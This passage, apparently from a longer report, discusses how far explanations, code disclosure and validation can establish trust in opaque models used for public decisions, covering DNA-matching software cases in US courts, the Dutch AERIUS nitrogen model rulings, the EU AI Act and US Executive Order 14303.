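In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues against using black box models for high-stakes decisions. She argues that an explanation of a black box cannot be completely faithful, because it would then be the model itself. An explanation that is right about 90% of cases is wrong about the rest, and users cannot tell which. Rudin also denies that opaque models are always more accurate. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to predict reoffending. A few short rules based on age, sex and past offences were about as accurate as COMPAS.

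This argument fits decisions about particular people or companies, especially when the inputs are already meaningful quantities such as ages, doses or emissions. If Medicare refuses someone a treatment, they deserve a reason they can challenge, and the model's average accuracy is not one. The argument is harder to apply to DNA, because nobody has a short list of rules that does what Evo 2 does. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a language model that is easier to interpret, and about 12 of its neurons are typically enough to reproduce a single prediction. But it has five layers and was trained on simple children's stories, so it is far simpler than Evo 2, which has 40 billion weights.

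Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defend opaque models in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021), an article about medicine. They argue that using one algorithm to explain another doesn't solve the problem of trust, because people then have to trust the explaining algorithm. This applies to sparse autoencoders, which are trained networks that need checks of their own. Durán and Jongsma would base trust on reliability instead. Evidence of reliability includes verification and validation, tests of whether small changes upset the results, a record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge. They add that a reliable output doesn't settle what a doctor ought to do with it.

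This argument suits weather forecasts, which agencies can score every day. It is weaker for AIM-NASH, whose record consists of agreement with expert panels, and it hardly helps with predictions of a chemical's long-term toxicity.

The philosopher of science Eamon Duede argues in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023) that scientists have always taken ideas from unreliable sources, including hunches, and that what matters is how they test them. If a model suggests a conjecture and a mathematician proves it, the model's opacity does not weaken the proof. *LAMBDA* contains a modest example. The genome models flagged 305 stretches of bacterial DNA that were missing from the list of known prophages. Without needing to know why the models had flagged them, Lindsey and colleagues examined the genes in each stretch and judged 22 to be likely viruses and 92 to be possible ones.

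Duede's argument therefore applies to government laboratories that use AI to propose experiments, provided they run those experiments. It also applies to interpretability. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) points out that interpretability explains the model, not the world, so an unfamiliar feature in Evo 2 is at most a hypothesis about biology.

But the argument covers only what a model proposes, because a later experiment will not catch a mistake in what the model discards, such as a study that EPA's screening software wrongly rejects.

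### What an auditor could certify

An accurate certificate based on interpretability would be narrow, naming the versions of the model and autoencoder, the data and the test. For Evo 2, an auditor could certify that feature 19746 in the published autoencoder detects prophages in 80 named genomes with a score of 0.636, and that the feature works poorly in some of them. For GraphCast, an auditor could certify that raising one feature by up to 10% strengthened the predicted storm in the cases tested.

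An auditor could also certify that a model contains a suspicious feature, such as the ones tied to GraphCast's mesh. But auditors cannot rule out shortcuts or biases while part of the model's activity remains unexplained and a different autoencoder could find different features. Theory also shows that inspecting a model's weights can miss some deliberate tampering. And no current method can certify, with the confidence a court or a patient might expect, why a model gave a particular answer.

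Inspection is more useful for deciding what to test next. If some of GraphCast's features depend on its mesh, NOAA could use forecasts it already scores to check whether its own version makes larger errors at the mesh points. If a genome model seems to rely on how common certain letters are, an auditor could change the letters around the binding site, but not the site itself, and see whether the prediction changes. Zhou and colleagues recommend using at least three explanation methods, comparing them with random scores, and reporting results for every test case instead of a few attractive examples. An agency could require all of this before accepting any explanation as evidence, though most of the genomics papers Zhou's team surveyed used too few methods to qualify.

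## DNA-matching software and access to source code in US courts

Evo 2's weights are public, but nobody can read them as a programmer reads code. American crime laboratories interpret mixed DNA with statistical software that programmers wrote and could explain, but some owners keep the code secret. Defendants have gone to court to see it, and in a few cases their experts have examined it.

### Mixed DNA and the likelihood ratio

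A crime laboratory measures only a standard set of places in the genome, called loci, where a short piece of DNA repeats a number of times that varies between people. Everyone inherits one version of each locus, called an allele, from each parent. If a bloodstain comes from one person, an analyst can compare its alleles directly with a suspect's.

A gun that several people have handled is much harder. Their alleles overlap, some fail to show up because there was too little DNA ("drop-out"), and stray fragments add others ("drop-in"). Probabilistic genotyping software calculates how probable the laboratory's measurements are under two competing assumptions, and divides one by the other to get a likelihood ratio (LR):

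LR = probability of the measurements if the suspect contributed / probability if an unrelated person contributed instead

A ratio above 1 supports the claim that the suspect contributed, and a ratio below 1 counts against it.

Suppose a stain comes from one person and shows only allele 12 at some locus. The suspect has alleles 12 and 15, and one in ten alleles in the population is a 12. If the suspect left the stain, the 15 dropped out and the 12 did not. If each copy drops out with probability d, the numerator of the likelihood ratio is d(1 − d). An unrelated person has two 12s with probability 0.01, in which case at least one showed up, or one 12 and a different allele with probability 0.18, in which case only the other allele dropped out. The denominator is therefore 0.01(1 − d²) + 0.18d(1 − d).

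For the same stain and suspect, the ratio is 4.7 with d = 0.4, which supports the prosecution, and 0.84 with d = 0.01, which slightly favours the suspect. Programs multiply the ratios from many loci, so small differences in such assumptions can have a large effect on the combined ratio.

In the simplest case, a likelihood ratio of 1,000 means that one unrelated person in a thousand would match as well as the suspect does, or about a thousand people in a city of a million. The ratio is therefore not the odds that the suspect is the source.

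### The request in State v. Pickett

On April 16, 2017, two police officers saw two men fire into a group of people in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. They arrested Corey Pickett and Jonathan Ferrara nearby, and police found two guns and a ski mask along the men's escape routes. Standard analysis identified Pickett as the main source of DNA in two samples from the mask, but it could not handle the samples from the guns. The state sent the data to Cybergenetics, a Pittsburgh company that makes the program TrueAllele. The program linked Pickett to a revolver and the mask but did not link Ferrara to any of the items.

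At the time, New Jersey's courts admitted a new scientific method only if scientists in the relevant field generally accepted it. Mark Perlin, who co-founded Cybergenetics and designed TrueAllele, testified for two days at a hearing on whether TrueAllele met that standard. Before cross-examining him, Pickett's lawyers requested the source code for the version used in the case, along with its design documents and records of bugs and changes. Their expert, systems engineer Nathaniel Adams, wanted to run the code as well as read it.

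Perlin answered that the code was a trade secret and that at least ten other groups had similar software. He estimated that someone reading the code's 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years. The company offered an inspection under supervision and video surveillance, with notes taken only by pen and paper. An expert who broke the terms would automatically owe $1 million.

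The trial judge refused the request in June 2020. The Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, reversed that decision on February 3, 2021, in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett*. It held that defendants who show a particular need may see the code and development records behind such evidence, under a protective order. Such an order lets certain people use confidential material for one case, with penalties if they disclose it. The judges noted that courts often allow this kind of access in civil lawsuits between companies. They also used Perlin's estimate against the company, reasoning that a supervised visit with a notepad is not a real inspection if reading the code takes eight years.

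Prosecutors had relied on 36 validation studies, seven of them in peer-reviewed journals. Perlin was an author of six of the seven. Upturn, a group that campaigns on technology and justice, told the court that the version of TrueAllele in Pickett's case was newer than all of those studies.

Cybergenetics' *TrueAllele® Source Code*, the company's list of rulings, shows that the trial court in Pickett's case issued a protective order on March 1. Schwartz reports in *Brief and Appendix on Behalf of the Attorney General Amicus Curiae* that the appeal court refused on March 2 to reconsider. On March 4 the state's Supreme Court put the case on hold so that prosecutors could seek leave to appeal. The company's list has no entry for the case after the prosecutors' motion of March 22, and it does not indicate that anyone reviewed the code for Pickett.

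### Errors in a breathalyser and two DNA programs

The appeal judges relied on a 2008 decision, State v. Chun, in which New Jersey's Supreme Court ordered the maker of the Alcotest 7110 breathalyser to disclose its code. Independent reviewers found significant errors. According to a defence lawyers' association that filed a brief in Pickett's case, two of these affected how prosecutors had used the results. A breathalyser is easier to check than TrueAllele because its reading can be compared with the true alcohol level from a blood test, whereas a likelihood ratio has no true value to compare it with. The judges regarded examining the code as the closest substitute for such a comparison.

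Their other main precedent was the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), which New York City's medical examiner developed and used in thousands of prosecutions. A federal judge ordered access to its code in 2016, as The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021) recounts, and Adams was among those who examined it. The program sometimes dropped a locus from the calculation without notifying the user. The programmers had apparently added this routine after a validation study, and it was missing from the program's published descriptions.

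The routine dropped a locus when certain frequencies added up to more than 0.97. This seems to mean that the sample included nearly all the alleles found in the population. Almost anyone would fit the sample at such a locus, so dropping it usually changes little. But if the suspect carries one of the few missing alleles, the locus is evidence in the suspect's favour, and the program discarded it.

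The Appellate Division concluded that FST overstated the likelihood of guilt and had to be abandoned. Schwartz, writing for New Jersey's attorney general, disputes this. A federal appeals court upheld the use of FST evidence in 2020, a New York state panel found no significant malfunction, and the laboratory attributed its switch away from FST to changing FBI standards. The routine altered the calculation whenever it ran, but neither side established how many verdicts it might have affected. It also made the program different from the one the laboratory had described to courts and scientists. Reviewers also noted untidy code in FST, which can indicate hidden faults but does not by itself make a result wrong.

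The judges' claim about STRmix, TrueAllele's main competitor, was less well supported. They wrote that analysts had discovered errors after a court forced STRmix's developers to reveal the code in 2015. In a correction titled *Incorrect comments relating to STRmix in State of New Jersey v Corey Pickett*, STRmix (2021) replied that nobody had found any of the program's 14 known faults by reviewing its code. Users or developers noticed three because of strange results, and found the other 11 by calculating intermediate steps a second way.

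Newspapers had linked one fault to 60 criminal cases in Queensland, which made it notorious. According to the developers, the laboratory reissued 24 statements before those cases reached court, and the ratios changed slightly or not at all. Some stayed the same because Australian laboratories report any ratio above 100 billion as 100 billion. The developers are defending their own product, but the judges conceded elsewhere in their opinion that testing had first detected the STRmix errors.

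Both validation and code inspection have missed faults in STRmix. The Queensland fault went undetected for nearly three years, despite validation and daily use. Outside experts also inspected the code three times and found no faults that affected its performance, although some were present at the time.

### Testing the program or reading its code

Developers argue that experiments show whether the software is reliable. A laboratory mixes DNA from known people, runs the software, and counts how often it links someone to the mixture who contributed nothing or misses someone who did. Perlin (2022), in *Innovation and Transparency for Reliable Forensic Software*, calls source code "entirely irrelevant" to such tests and says defence experts can run TrueAllele free of charge. Schwartz adds that with two programs whose code anyone can read, testing produced unusual results that revealed errors,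 and programmers then traced the errors to the code.

Tests can also check whether the ratios are the right size, even though no single ratio has a true value. If the software's probabilities are correct, at most one unrelated person in 1,000 should get a ratio of 1,000 or more. This is because measurements that give such a ratio are at least 1,000 times as probable for a contributor as for an unrelated person, and the probabilities for a contributor cannot add up to more than 1. If a tester runs 10,000 known non-contributors through the software and 50 get ratios of 1,000 or more, that is strong evidence of a fault.

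Another check is to run other programs on the same data. In a California murder case from 1977, TrueAllele gave a ratio of 1.6 quintillion. Perlin lists results from eight other methods, including about 25 quadrillion from STRmix and 5 billion from a program called LRmix. All of them pointed towards the suspect. TrueAllele's figure is about 66 times STRmix's, and the comparison does not show which is closer to the right answer. The difference hardly matters when both numbers are enormous, but with a fainter sample, a gap of that size could decide whether the evidence helps the prosecution at all.

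The defence first replies that a program may follow one set of instructions when a number is below a threshold and another when it is above. The computer scientists Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews told the New Jersey court that TrueAllele is "non-continuous," so correct results on some samples do not guarantee correct results on others. FST's hidden routine had such a threshold at 0.97. A test set in which no sample crossed that threshold would never have run the routine, however many samples it contained.

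In a declaration for another defendant, Adams and Matthews (2021) also distinguish the validation that forensic laboratories do from the verification that software engineers do. The National Research Council drew a similar distinction with its bowling ball example.

Some of the defence's claims are stronger than the evidence supports. The STRmix record contradicts Heimdahl and Matthews's (2020) claim that flaws in DNA-matching programs, including STRmix, often went undiscovered until a court case led to a code review. They also cited an industry average of six flaws per 1,000 lines of code, which would imply about 1,000 flaws in TrueAllele, but an average can't show that any of those flaws changes a likelihood ratio.

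Reading the source code and testing the program are most useful together. A reviewer who finds a threshold of 0.97 in the code knows which unusual samples to prepare, and can use a strange test result to decide which part of the code to read next. Neither method works well if the reviewer cannot match the code to the running program.

### The code that reviewers received in United States v. Ellis

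Federal prosecutors used a TrueAllele ratio of 21.4 trillion to link Lafon Ellis, a Pittsburgh man, to a handgun. According to *United States v. Lafon Ellis* (2021), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania, Cybergenetics was unwilling to disclose its code but proposed terms for a protective order. The court ordered disclosure in February 2021. The Markup reported that defence teams were first offered a read-only iPad and then won an electronic copy they could run.

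The review did not go as planned, according to *Litigating DNA Software Panel* (Matthews, 2022), an account by one of Ellis's experts. The reviewers received two computers. One ran TrueAllele but did not show how it worked inside. The other held source code that they could not build into a working program, because files and supporting software were missing, the folder structure was gone, the operating system was the wrong one, and there were no build instructions.

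The reviewers therefore could not confirm that the running program came from the code they had been given. Two copies can carry the same version number and still differ. The reviewers also could not follow Ellis's data through the calculation step by step, which is how programmers normally look for a fault in a particular result. Prosecutors argued that testing individual functions was enough and that a full working copy would put the company's secrets at too much risk. Matthews replied that anyone who could read the code already had the secrets. This seems right about the code itself, though a complete copy would be more valuable to a thief.

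Perlin describes the same dispute as a series of escalating demands, first to read the code, then to have a copy, then to run it, and finally to rebuild the whole system. Each demand goes further than the last, but meeting it also answers a question that the previous one leaves open. Ellis pleaded guilty, so no trial tested what the experts had learned.

### Rulings that admit the evidence without the code

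Most courts have not followed Pickett. In *The People v. John Wakefield* (DiFiore, 2022), New York's highest court held that a trial judge did not err in refusing to order disclosure of TrueAllele's code. Cybergenetics' *Appellate Decisions* (2026) counts more than fifty rulings that admitted TrueAllele evidence and nine appeals that all upheld it.

The most important recent decision is *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, written by Judge Bove. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, issued it on March 26, 2026. Police had found a gun in a bag with Anderson's identification, and TrueAllele gave a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion. The court held that prosecutors could show the method was testable without disclosing its source code. Testability is one of the factors federal judges consider before admitting scientific evidence.

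Anderson's lawyers had received the algorithm, a log of changes to the code, and an opportunity to use a computer running TrueAllele with about 27,000 DNA profiles from a university. Five other programs had given similar ratios. The court also cited a study by Perlin and Virginia's forensic laboratory that found one false positive per 20,000 comparisons.

For Anderson's own result, Perlin estimated an error rate of about one in 146 trillion. No laboratory could run enough comparisons to observe such a rate, so the estimate depends on the statistical model being right. By the method used above for hurricanes, even 27,000 independent tests without an error would only rule out failure rates above about one in 9,000. The court did not need proof of the estimated rate, because federal law requires a method only to be reliable enough for a jury to hear about it, not to be correct. Any remaining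 doubts were a matter for cross-examination.

The Third Circuit and the New Jersey judges also disagreed about who has to accept the software. The New Jersey judges counted computer scientists as one of the relevant scientific communities, while the Third Circuit treated acceptance among forensic DNA specialists as enough.

One of Anderson's experts had examined the code in Ellis's case but identified no specific fault. The court counted this against the defence, and noted that Anderson had not asked for relief from the earlier protective order to present anything found in that review. Under such orders, a reviewer may be unable to use in one trial what they learned in another. The judge eventually lifted the order covering FST's code, and the news organisation ProPublica published the code, so anyone could check it.

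New Jersey has since admitted STRmix evidence as well. In *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*, Lemieux (2025) found the program reliable after a twelve-day hearing, while still quoting Pickett on how such software works. The judge remarked that the defence's computer scientists called a comprehensive review essential but had not completed one for the hearing. That criticism is fair on the evidence in that case, but the reviewers' difficulties in Ellis suggest that such a review may be hard to complete even with a court order.

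### Source code when the behaviour is in the weights

An order like the one in Pickett would be less useful for a learned model such as AIM-NASH, because the model's code mostly describes how to train and run the networks. The order would still expose the ordinary software around the networks. A rule in that software that discarded certain slides before scoring, or rounded a score in one direction, would be as visible as the 0.97 threshold was in FST.

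The networks themselves contain no such line of code. A model could learn to treat samples from one laboratory differently, but that behaviour would be spread over a great many weights, and a reviewer could not tell from them which unusual sample to test next. The defence's objection to validation therefore applies to learned models too, but access to source code, the remedy it proposed, would mostly not help.

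To give a defendant comparable access, a court would have to order more than source code. The reviewer would need runnable weights, the training data, the developer's test results, and a way to confirm that the disclosed weights are the ones used in the case. That confirmation is fairly easy if somebody recorded a digital fingerprint of the weights when the model ran, because comparing fingerprints shows whether two files are identical. The reviewer could then run the defendant's own data through the model with full access to its workings, as Ellis's experts wanted to do. They could change one input at a time and see how the result changed, though they might still be unable to explain why.

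## The Dutch nitrogen model and the duty to disclose

In 2017, Dutch judges ruled that the government must publish the reasoning behind its AERIUS program without being asked. AERIUS calculates how much nitrogen a farm, road or building project will deposit on protected natural areas, and permits depend on the result. American defendants, by contrast, had to ask a judge for TrueAllele's source code, and the few who got it saw it under a protective order.

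Ammonia from manure and nitrogen oxides from engines act as fertiliser. On heaths and bogs, they help grasses crowd out rarer plants. European law lets authorities approve a project only if they are certain that it will not harm a protected site. Dutch courts treated any increase in nitrogen on an overloaded site as possibly harmful, even 0.02 moles (about 0.3 grams) per hectare per year.

### How AERIUS calculates a deposit

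Like TrueAllele, AERIUS is conventional scientific software rather than a trained model. It calculates a deposit in five steps.

1. The user enters each source of nitrogen, such as the type of barn and number of animals, or a road's traffic, speed limit and congestion.
2. The program multiplies these by emission factors. If a cow in a certain barn gives off 13 kg of ammonia a year, 100 cows give off 1,300 kg.
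3. A dispersion model calculates how wind and weather spread the gas. AERIUS uses a model called SRM2 for road traffic at short range and another, OPS, for everything else.
4. The program works out how much of the gas settles on the ground or comes down with rain.
5. It reports the deposit for each hexagon of one hectare in the protected areas.

For gas that settles in dry weather, the fourth step is roughly this:

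deposit = concentration × settling speed × time

If a farm adds 0.001 micrograms of ammonia to each cubic metre of air over a bog, and the gas settles at 1 cm per second, about 3.2 grams per hectare will land on the bog in a year. That is 0.19 moles, nearly ten times the increase that the courts considered possibly harmful. But the air over Dutch farmland often holds several micrograms per cubic metre, so no instrument could pick out the farm's share. Researchers can compare AERIUS's totals with measurements, but they cannot score its estimate for one farm the way NOAA scores a forecast.

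### What the challengers could not check

From July 2015, permits came under a national programme called the PAS. The government expected nitrogen deposits to fall and allotted part of that fall to farms, builders and road planners as room for new emissions. A project that added no more than 1 mole per hectare usually needed no permit. For projects that added more, AERIUS showed whether enough room remained. By the end of 2016, applicants had filed 3,103 notifications and 4,299 permit applications.

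An environmental group, Werkgroep Behoud de Peel, challenged the permits of six farms near the Peel bogs in the south. AERIUS and 190 factsheets were free on a public website, so the group could run the program itself, but it could not find out where some of the numbers came from. On 17 May 2017, the country's highest general administrative court, a division of the Council of State, agreed with the group on many of these points (Raad van State, 2017).

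| What the government assumed | What outsiders could not check |
|---|---|
| Deposits would keep falling under existing policy | How the forecast allowed for ammonia levels in the air, which had not fallen since 2000 |
| Planning for 2.5% economic growth left a safety buffer | What growth the government really expected, and so how big the buffer was |
| Cleaner barns would reduce deposits on the Peel bogs | Whether the forecast allowed for farmers moving animals closer to the bogs |
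| A certain share of farms in each province would close | Where the percentages came from, since they were not in the report that officials cited |

The most important assumption was the first, that average nitrogen deposition would fall by 385 moles per hectare between 2012 and 2030, with 315 of those coming from existing policy. If deposition did not fall as expected, the government would have allowed emissions that there was no room for. The province that had issued the permits said the forecast took the ammonia measurements into account, but the judges found no document that showed how.

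The judges did not accept every complaint. The group pointed out that 59% of farms inspected in one province had broken the rules for the air scrubbers that remove ammonia from barns, but the judges thought newer rules on electronic monitoring were a sufficient answer.

The judges wrote that such a system can be a "black box" to people who want to challenge a permit, which puts them at a disadvantage against the government. They therefore ordered the responsible ministers to publish the choices, data and assumptions in full, on time, without being asked, and in a form outsiders can use. Citizens must be able to examine this material or have an expert do it, and judges need it to decide whether a permit is lawful. The law requires certainty beforehand, so promising to monitor the results and adjust later was not enough.

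AERIUS's equations were open and a specialist could follow them, so it was not a black box in either of the usual senses. But the group did not have the reasons for the numbers that officials had entered, and some of those reasons may never have been written down. Van Amerongen and Schuurmans (2019), in *Advies van een deskundige of algoritme?*, accordingly read the duty as applying mainly to data, assumptions and choices, and much less to an algorithm's technical side.

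This also explains how two facts that seemed to favour AERIUS could be true without helping the government. The program was open to everyone, and RIVM, the national institute for public health and the environment, had found that it worked correctly and matched the institute's other systems. RIVM's check was not an independent audit, because RIVM had taken over the management of AERIUS. But even a perfect audit of the calculations would not have supplied a source for the percentage of farms expected to close.

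The judges expected that the government could repair these faults. The PAS ended in May 2019 for a different reason. Following a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, the Dutch court held that the government could not issue permits based on future improvements that were still uncertain. AERIUS remained the compulsory tool for the calculation after the programme ended.

### What the government must publish unasked

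A duty to publish everything could overwhelm both sides with documents. The Raad van State addressed this problem in its ruling of 18 July 2018 on the Blankenburg link, a motorway near Rotterdam, by distinguishing between two kinds of input. The minister had to disclose, without being asked, the choices behind the data entered for this road, such as traffic volumes and speed limits. Standard material, such as the national map of background nitrogen and the dispersion models, only had to be available on request.

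The conservation groups in that case wanted the complete inputs, about 1,500 pages of maps and tables. The minister delivered them on 20 April 2018, six days before the hearing, which was too late to add them to the case file. The judges did not blame the minister, because the groups had made clear only on 10 April that they wanted the data in that form. The ruling is reasonable about the paperwork, but it requires challengers to know early what to ask for, and a small group without a modeller might not know.

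The groups also argued that a calculation based on models should include a margin for uncertainty. The court rejected this in a few lines, because the law required the minister to use AERIUS and prescribed a method for roads that had no such margin. The groups therefore could not make the government state how far off the numbers might be, although they were entitled to see them.

A month later, the Dutch Supreme Court applied the same duty to property tax. A homeowner had asked how a municipality's software valued the land, and the municipality replied that it could not extract the figures. The appeal court had already rejected that excuse and held that the municipality must organise its records so that it can retrieve the figures. Van Amerongen and Schuurmans write that municipalities value homes by software but, when an owner goes to court, often hire a valuer to defend the result using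 three comparable houses. The software uses far more sales and may well be more accurate, but the valuer's report is easier to explain, so the municipality has little reason to improve the software.

### Public code and an entry in the register

AERIUS is now unusually open. The Algorithm Register, the national list of algorithms that Dutch authorities use, has an entry titled *AERIUS* that links to the source code of both AERIUS and OPS and to a data handbook. The entry gives the legal basis for each part of the program and notes that the developers update it every year. This makes it fairly easy to establish which version produced a result. But the field for an impact assessment was still blank in April 2025, and the paragraph on risk management contains little more than a statement that plans exist.

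The register is a poor guide to the full range of AI the government uses. *Netherlands* (Verboeket and van den Brink, 2026), a survey of Dutch law, reports that registration is still voluntary and that many government AI systems are missing. It also cites the national audit office, which found in 2024 that most of the AI systems that agencies reported had no impact assessment.

The most important scrutiny of AERIUS came from a committee of scientists, chaired by the environmental scientist Leen Hordijk, that the government appointed after the PAS collapsed. In June 2020 the committee concluded that the Dutch models and data were good enough to estimate nitrogen across the country. But it found AERIUS unsuitable for deciding individual permits, because its results for single hectares were more detailed than the science could support.

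A model can estimate average nitrogen deposition over a large area well and deposition on a single hectare poorly, because averaging reduces errors, as it does when NOAA combines forecasts. If the estimates for 100 hectares were each typically wrong by 50%, their average would typically be wrong by only 5%, or more if neighbouring hectares share errors. But a permit may depend on the estimate for one hectare, and averaging doesn't reduce the error in that estimate.

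Anyone could have downloaded AERIUS and confirmed that it gave the same answer every time, but the committee was asking whether the model was valid for a particular purpose. To answer that, the committee needed specialists and measurements, and it recommended more measurements.

### From 5 to 25 kilometres

The committee also criticised AERIUS for counting nitrogen from road traffic only up to 5 kilometres away, while counting nitrogen from farms and factories at any distance. As a result, nitrogen that landed on a bog 10 kilometres away counted against a project if it came from a barn but not if it came from traffic.

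A court soon considered the limit in a dispute over extending the A15 motorway near Arnhem. The decision to build the extension had drawn 48 objections, and the judges heard the case in the same month the committee published its final report. In Raad van State's *Uitspraak 201702813/1/R3* (2021), the court held that the minister had not properly justified the 5-kilometre limit.

The government responded with a single limit of 25 kilometres for every kind of source, which it built into AERIUS in January 2022. This made the area counted for roads 25 times as large, but it also meant that permits for farms and factories no longer counted nitrogen deposited more than 25 kilometres away. The government argued that the model could not reliably attribute nitrogen to a single project at greater distances, and that national policy should deal with the rest. The court later accepted the new limit in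 the same motorway case.

The debate has since moved from distance to quantity. In 2025 the government said it wanted AERIUS to disregard any contribution below 1 mole per hectare per year, again because the model could not attribute such small amounts to one project. That is 200 times the existing cut-off of 0.005 moles. Under the PAS, most projects below 1 mole had also needed no permit. There is a scientific case for some higher cut-off, as the Hordijk committee's doubts about local precision suggest. But many small contributions can add up to a large one, so the nitrogen from a thousand farms can be harmful even if the model cannot reliably attribute a share to each farm.

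Openness helped in the dispute over roads because the 5-kilometre limit was a single number in a published method. Opponents could point to it, work out whom it favoured and demand a reason. Public code lets people find such limits even when the documentation doesn't mention them. It was much harder to decide whether 5 or 25 kilometres was scientifically defensible, because that depends on how well a dispersion model performs far from the source. The government drew on work by RIVM and the research institute TNO for the 25-kilometre limit.

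The judges had also needed help in the earlier farm cases. Raad van State's *Uitspraak 201600614/3/R2* records that a foundation advising administrative courts on environmental matters wrote an expert report at the court's request. The judges used the report in 2017 when they found that nitrogen could rise locally if a farm near a bog expanded and farms elsewhere closed.

De Poorter and Goossens (2019), in *Effectieve rechtsbescherming bij algoritmische besluitvorming in het bestuursrecht*, doubt for this reason that a right to information is enough. They warn of a "transparency fallacy", the illusion that disclosing how a system works improves its decisions. The history of AERIUS only partly supports them, because disclosure did change the treatment of roads, although it took a committee of scientists, a lawsuit and several years.

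### Whether a learned model could meet the duty

If the government replaced OPS with a neural network trained on measured nitrogen, some of the duty would be as easy to meet as before. Officials could still publish the number of cows and the traffic on each road. They could also publish the developers' choices, such as which measuring stations they used and which kind of error they trained the model to reduce. The choice of error can matter a great deal, as NOAA's trouble with hurricane strength suggests.

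Training data count as standard material, so the government would have to supply them on request. It could do so if it owned the data, but a company that built the model might refuse to share them. Dutch law lets an agency withhold documents from the other side for compelling reasons, unless the law on open government requires their release.

The assumptions would be the main difficulty. Somebody chose the 5-kilometre limit in AERIUS and could be asked why. A neural network might learn to ignore roads beyond that distance without anyone choosing the limit, because few of its training measurements came from farther away. An opponent with access to the model could still discover the limit by moving an imaginary road away from a bog, a kilometre at a time, until the predicted deposit dropped to zero. The minister could then explain what the tests showed, but perhaps not why the model behaved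 that way.

It is unclear whether a court would accept this. If the duty concerns data and choices more than technique, as van Amerongen and Schuurmans think, good test results and full training data might be enough. Other Dutch rules are stricter. Verboeket and van den Brink cite government guidelines that advise agencies against using algorithms too complex to explain reasonably. A law on partnerships that pool data, for instance to fight organised crime, forbids algorithms whose results nobody can trace and verify.

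The duty would also require good records. In Tilburg University's *Algorithmic government* (2020), Goossens points out that a court looks back to the moment of the decision, so it must know which rule and data the system used then. For a model that keeps learning, this could mean storing a copy for every decision. A locked model largely avoids the problem, since one copy covers every decision made with that version.

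### The EU AI Act's exemption for research

The European Union's AI Act would add little to these duties in a case like this. AERIUS probably falls outside the Act, which does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people. A neural network that replaced OPS would be covered, unless an exemption applied.

One of the Act's exemptions covers AI systems and models built and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A university could train a nitrogen model and study its predictions without meeting the Act's requirements. The exemption would end once a province used the model to decide on permits, because research would no longer be its only purpose. A general-purpose model that scientists use does not qualify either, because it was not built solely for research.

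Losing the exemption does not by itself bring heavy obligations. The Act reserves its strictest rules, such as those on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used to decide who receives public benefits, to assess evidence in criminal cases, or as a safety component in critical infrastructure. The list does not include environmental permits or ordinary weather forecasting. A Dutch farmer or conservation group would therefore still depend mainly on the duty that the judges laid down in 2017.

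The high-risk rules have also been delayed. The Act came into force in August 2024, and the rules for the listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. High-risk systems that public authorities already use when the rules begin have until August 2030 to comply.

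## What US law makes agencies disclose about their models

The broadest US duty to publish scientific models comes from Executive Order 14303, which President Donald Trump signed on May 23, 2025 (Federal Register, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, 2025). The order covers science that an agency expects to have a clear and substantial effect on important public policies or private-sector decisions. Agencies must publish the data and conclusions from such science and, under section 4(b), the models they used to produce it, including source code where there is any.

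The order criticizes earlier practice, including the National Marine Fisheries Service's reliance on a worst-case projection of the right whale population that the agency thought was very likely wrong. The agency's proposed measures threatened Maine's lobster fishery, and a federal appeals court overturned the agency's opinion behind them.

The order also makes it harder for agencies to withhold models under the Freedom of Information Act. EPA withheld its impact assessments from PEER under Exemption 5 of that act, which protects internal deliberation. Staff may no longer use that exemption to withhold a model covered by the order unless the head of the agency approves in writing, after notifying the White House science office. This restriction mentions only models, so it would not clearly help PEER get documents about a model.

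### Applying the order to a rented model

Suppose an agency pays a company for online access to a model that predicts how toxic a chemical is. Staff submit each chemical's structure, receive a score, and use the scores to set a limit on a solvent in drinking water. The order has enough exceptions that the agency could comply while publishing almost nothing about the model.

| Limit in the order | Effect on the rented model |
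|---|---|
| The agency judges whether the science is influential | A national limit on a solvent almost certainly qualifies, but no outsider makes that judgment |
| The duty covers only what the agency possesses | The agency has the structures, the scores and its contract; the company has the weights, code and training data |
| Policies protecting confidential business information still apply | The agency can withhold test results that the company supplied in confidence |
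| Publication must be practicable and within the agency's authority | The agency can point to a contract that forbids publication |
| Models that guide enforcement are exempt | The agency need not disclose a version that helps inspectors choose which factories to visit |
| The agency head decides whether the order applies to national or homeland security work | An agency head could treat protecting the water supply as homeland security |
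| The White House budget office can waive any requirement for good cause | The agency could ask for an exception |
| A senior appointee in the agency handles complaints | Nobody outside the agency decides whether it broke the order |
| The order creates no right to sue | Neither a solvent maker nor a resident can ask a court to enforce it |

The limit to records an agency possesses matters most here. An agency that rents a model does not have its weights or training data, so it cannot disclose them. If the agency had built the same model itself, it would have both and would need a reason to withhold them.

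The order also does not mention weights. A learned model's source code would be nearly useless without them, so the sensible reading is that "models" includes weights. An agency could still choose a narrower reading, and nobody could ask a court to correct it.

One clause that might help says agencies must, as far as practicable, require contractors to follow the order's rules as if they were employees. The agency could use this to insist that the company describe its model's assumptions and uncertainties, though it would probably have to do so before signing the contract.

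The Department of Justice's *New Executive Order on “Gold Standard Science”* (2025) advises staff who handle records requests that exemptions still apply to classified information, information that other statutes protect, confidential business information and personal privacy. For a rented model, the business exemption would probably come up most often.

The exception for enforcement is reasonable because a polluter who could run the model might learn how to avoid inspection, but it also makes mistakes harder to find. EPA (2025) lists a trial model for helping with facility inspections among the 18 AI uses the agency had publicly reported by August 2024. If such a model kept sending inspectors to the places they had visited most often before, the public would be unlikely to notice.

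### How NOAA and EPA planned to comply

A month after the order, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued guidance on carrying it out. OSTP (2025) asks agencies to make raw data and analytical tools public "when feasible and lawful", and to encourage researchers to deposit code where appropriate. This is weaker than the order's wording on models. The guidance also requires each agency to publish an annual progress report.

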